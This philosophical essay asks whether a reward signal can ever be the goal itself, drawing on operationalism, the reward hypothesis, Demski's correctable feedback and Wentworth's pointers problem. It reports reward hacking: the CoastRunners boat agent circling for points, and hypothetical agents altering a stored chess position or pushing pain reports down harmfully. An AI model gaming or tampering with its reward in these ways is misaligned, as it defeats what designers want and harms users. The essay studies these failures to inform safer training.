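Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they measure the distance to the moon by timing light. Bridgman thought the two methods defined two different concepts, which strictly should have two names. He allowed a single name, only for convenience, if both methods gave the same numbers wherever both could be used.

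The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if every procedure defined its own quantity, every method would be automatically valid. Regnault could not have found fault with mercury thermometers, because each kind of glass would have defined its own temperature. Carl Hempel objected that scientists would need endless new concepts, one for every procedure, and could no longer describe nature with a few connected laws. By 1938 Bridgman himself admitted that his slogan was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

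Some philosophers of psychology defend a more modest operationalism. On this view, researchers who don't yet know what makes people score well on an intelligence test can define intelligence, for now, as the score on that test. They don't deny that something independent of the test produces the scores, but they wait for better evidence before describing it, and they revise the test as evidence comes in. In the meantime they can say how repeatable the scores are, but not how accurate.

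A developer could similarly report that a model gained four points on version 3 of a helpfulness questionnaire, without claiming that it had become more helpful. That report would be honest, but it wouldn't make the score safer to train on, because the learner will raise the score by whatever means work, however carefully the developer describes the result.

### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20%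 more than human players.

The game counted the points correctly, so a strict operationalist who defined success as the score would have to call this excellent racing. The researchers considered it a failure, which shows that they had wanted something other than a high score. They could have found this out earlier by imagining a high score earned in an unexpected way and asking whether they would be pleased.

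That question is hard to answer for every possible trick. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects similar cases, recommends distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. Shi and Knox suggest using several measures, chosen so that a learner could game all of them only by doing roughly what the designers want. For the boat, these might be progress around the course, finishing position and damage. They would have ruled out staying in the lagoon, though a learner may still exploit several measures at once.

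### Chess, proofs and pain

Board games are a better candidate than boat races. In chess, checkmate is a win by definition, so it can't be an inaccurate measure of who won. Designers are usually delighted when a chess program wins with a move no expert would have chosen.

But the reward is a number that a computer records, and the record can be wrong. A bug could credit the win to the wrong player, or an agent with access to the stored position could remove its opponent's queen. Winning can also depend on the designers' choice of rules. In a close game of Go, Chinese and Japanese scoring can produce different winners. And designers often want more than wins. A chess tutor rewarded for winning earns the full reward if it beats a beginner in ten moves every time, even if the beginner gives up chess as a result.

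In formal mathematics, Lean's kernel applies the system's rules, but its verdict doesn't define whether a proof is valid. If the kernel accepted a false step because of a bug, mathematicians would say that the kernel was wrong and repair it. They couldn't call it wrong if "valid" just meant "accepted by this version of the kernel".

Bridgman also counted "paper-and-pencil" operations, so he could have replied that the operation defining validity is following the rules correctly, by hand or by machine. But any particular person or program can fail to follow the rules, so a verdict can still be mistaken. The physicist Henry Margenau thought that including such operations made operationalism trivial and that excluding them made it too restrictive.

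A signal that a proof is valid captures nearly everything a developer wants if the goal is only to prove one formal statement. If the goal is to prove the theorem that the statement was meant to express, the developer also has to consider whether the statement expresses it correctly.

Pain is different because nobody has written down rules for it. If someone sincerely says their head hurts, it is hard to imagine a doctor proving them wrong with a scanner. Philosophers disagree about whether such a report could be mistaken. Even if it couldn't, the pain rating used in training can still be wrong, because people press the wrong button, misremember how they felt that morning, or report less pain to please a friendly assistant.

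Reducing pain is also rarely a designer's only goal. An assistant could lower the reports of pain by recommending strong painkillers to someone with a broken ankle, who then walks on it. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes a discussion in which Richard Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas considered how pain and reward can differ. An athlete in training may accept pain to achieve a goal, and even accurate reports of that pain don't measure progress towards the goal.

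In all three cases, the recorded signal could be wrong. But for chess and proofs, people have defined the target precisely, much as they have defined the second, even though every clock is slightly off. A signal for such a target can be nearly perfect if the target is all that the designers want.

### The reward hypothesis

Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives. If it is true, one might think a reward can be the goal itself, whatever the goal is.

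Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the reward hypothesis holds. They represent a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles that lead to different histories. They prove that a suitable reward exists exactly when these preferences meet five conditions. Four are standard in decision theory. For example, the preferences must rank any two options or treat them as equally good, and if they rank A above B and B above C, they must rank A above C.

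The fifth condition concerns time. It ensures that the value of a history that begins with a certain step is

reward for the step + γ × value of the rest,

where γ is between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step. Suppose winning a match is worth 10, losing it is worth 0, and a day of practice beforehand has a reward of −1 and a γ of 0.9. Practice followed by a win is then worth 8, and practice followed by a loss is worth −1. The gap has shrunk from 10 to 9, as γ requires. Someone who valued a win only if they had practised for it would break the condition, because practice would then create a gap where there had been none.

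Some goals don't meet such conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the hypothesis excludes goals whose parts can't be compared, which some people think is true of justice and mercy. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argue that no single reward that depends only on the latest step can express certain tasks, including some that involve several objectives or risk aversion. This conflicts less with Bowling and colleagues than the title suggests, since they too conclude that the hypothesis holds only for a certain kind of goal.

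A more important objection is that the learner is trained to maximise the reward, which may not match what the designers want. If their preferences meet the theorem's conditions, a matching reward exists, but they may not have found it. In the boat race, the researchers used the score as the reward, although a reward for finishing quickly would have matched their goal much better.

Bowling and colleagues extend their result to cases where the preferences belong to a designer who may be a different agent from the learner. This matters when the learner's observations leave something out. If a sleep tracker gives the same readings on a good night and a bad one, no reward calculated from those readings can favour the good night. Someone who can tell the nights apart would have to supply the reward, and their information will have gaps too.

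### Feedback that stays open to correction

Abram Demski argues in *Learning Normativity* (2020) that designers should stop looking for a perfect signal. Machine-learning researchers often judge a system against a "gold standard", such as a set of expert labels. Demski describes this standard as a proxy that people have agreed to treat as good enough.

Demski's main example is language. No known set of rules fully captures correct English, and neither does a collection of texts, because writers make mistakes. Speakers' judgements are good evidence but sometimes wrong. Children still learn the language, and some eventually use it better than their teachers.

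A learner can allow for mistakes by treating each label as evidence instead of fact. Suppose a system gives a Spanish sentence a 50% chance of being correct, and a rater who is right 84% of the time approves it. The system should then raise that probability to 84%. If two equally reliable raters then reject the sentence, and all three raters make their mistakes independently, the probability should fall to 16%, which means the first label was probably wrong.

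However, someone had to supply the 84% figure and the assumption of independence, and either could be wrong. Demski also wants systems to learn what feedback means. A system might discover that a rater is careless just before lunch, or that people who call an answer "weird" sometimes mean unusual and sometimes mean bad. An examiner from Madrid might mark *vos tenés* ("you have") as a mistake, although it is standard in Buenos Aires. A system that could reinterpret the mark would treat it as evidence about usage in Madrid and keep the phrase for pupils in Argentina.

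This leads to a regress. If designers can't write down what people value, they can have a system learn it, but then they have to specify how it should learn. They can have it learn that too, and so on. Demski thinks each step helps, although none gives the designers a function they would be happy to have a system maximise without limit. The proposed solution is a single system that accepts corrections at every level, including corrections to how it handles corrections. Demski sketched a design for one but conceded that it fell short because its interpretation of each piece of feedback could never change.

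The argument that any piece of feedback might be wrong is convincing, even for the record of a chess game. The claim that no level can have a fully defined target is less certain. It seems right for good Spanish or helpful advice, but chess has written rules. Designers also may not need perfection, and Demski leaves open whether getting 99% of the way would be good enough for safety.

### Caring about things nobody observes

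John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives a different reason why a signal usually can't be the goal. People care about things in their model of the world, such as trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. Someone can want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy, even though nothing they observe will ever show whether the friend is.

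Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows a person pictures of possible worlds to rank. In some of these worlds, a mass killing is taking place in a distant country, but the person notices it and ranks the world low only if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system may infer that the person wants killings kept out of the news. Better cameras wouldn't fix this, because the person wants the killings not to happen, even if every picture looks peaceful.

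It is hard to say what the system should aim at instead. It can't just aim at whatever the person's concepts refer to, because some refer to nothing, as in Wentworth's example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Even when a concept refers to something real, the system may divide up the world differently and have no matching concept. Wentworth calls finding the match, where there is one, the pointers problem.

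Pain is at least a partial exception to Wentworth's argument. Someone with a headache wants the feeling itself to stop, and they are aware of that feeling in a way they can't be aware of a stranger's happiness. For most other goals, the argument is a serious problem for defining the target by what a person reports or a sensor records. Having the designers supply the reward directly wouldn't solve the problem, because the argument applies to their experience too.

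### If everything is a proxy

Someone could conclude from this that every training signal is a proxy. The obvious objection is that the word would then apply equally to Lean's check of a proof and a stranger's guess about a recipe, so calling a reward a proxy would be no reason to worry about it.

The objection works against using "proxy" as an accusation, but not against the causal definition, because we can still ask which target the signal is supposed to track, what else moves it, and by how much. All measurements contain some error, but it is still useful to know that one scale is accurate to a gram and another to a kilogram.

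The word "proxy" also implies that the signal stands in for something. Wentworth makes a similar point about the pictures of possible worlds. We can call the person's estimate of a world mistaken only if there is a real value for it to differ from. So "everything is a proxy" can be true only of signals, not of the goals they stand in for.

Some signals may not even be proxies. A meter for the happiness of ghosts would have no target, so correcting its errors would be pointless. A helpfulness score could have a milder version of this problem if helpfulness turns out not to be a single quantity.
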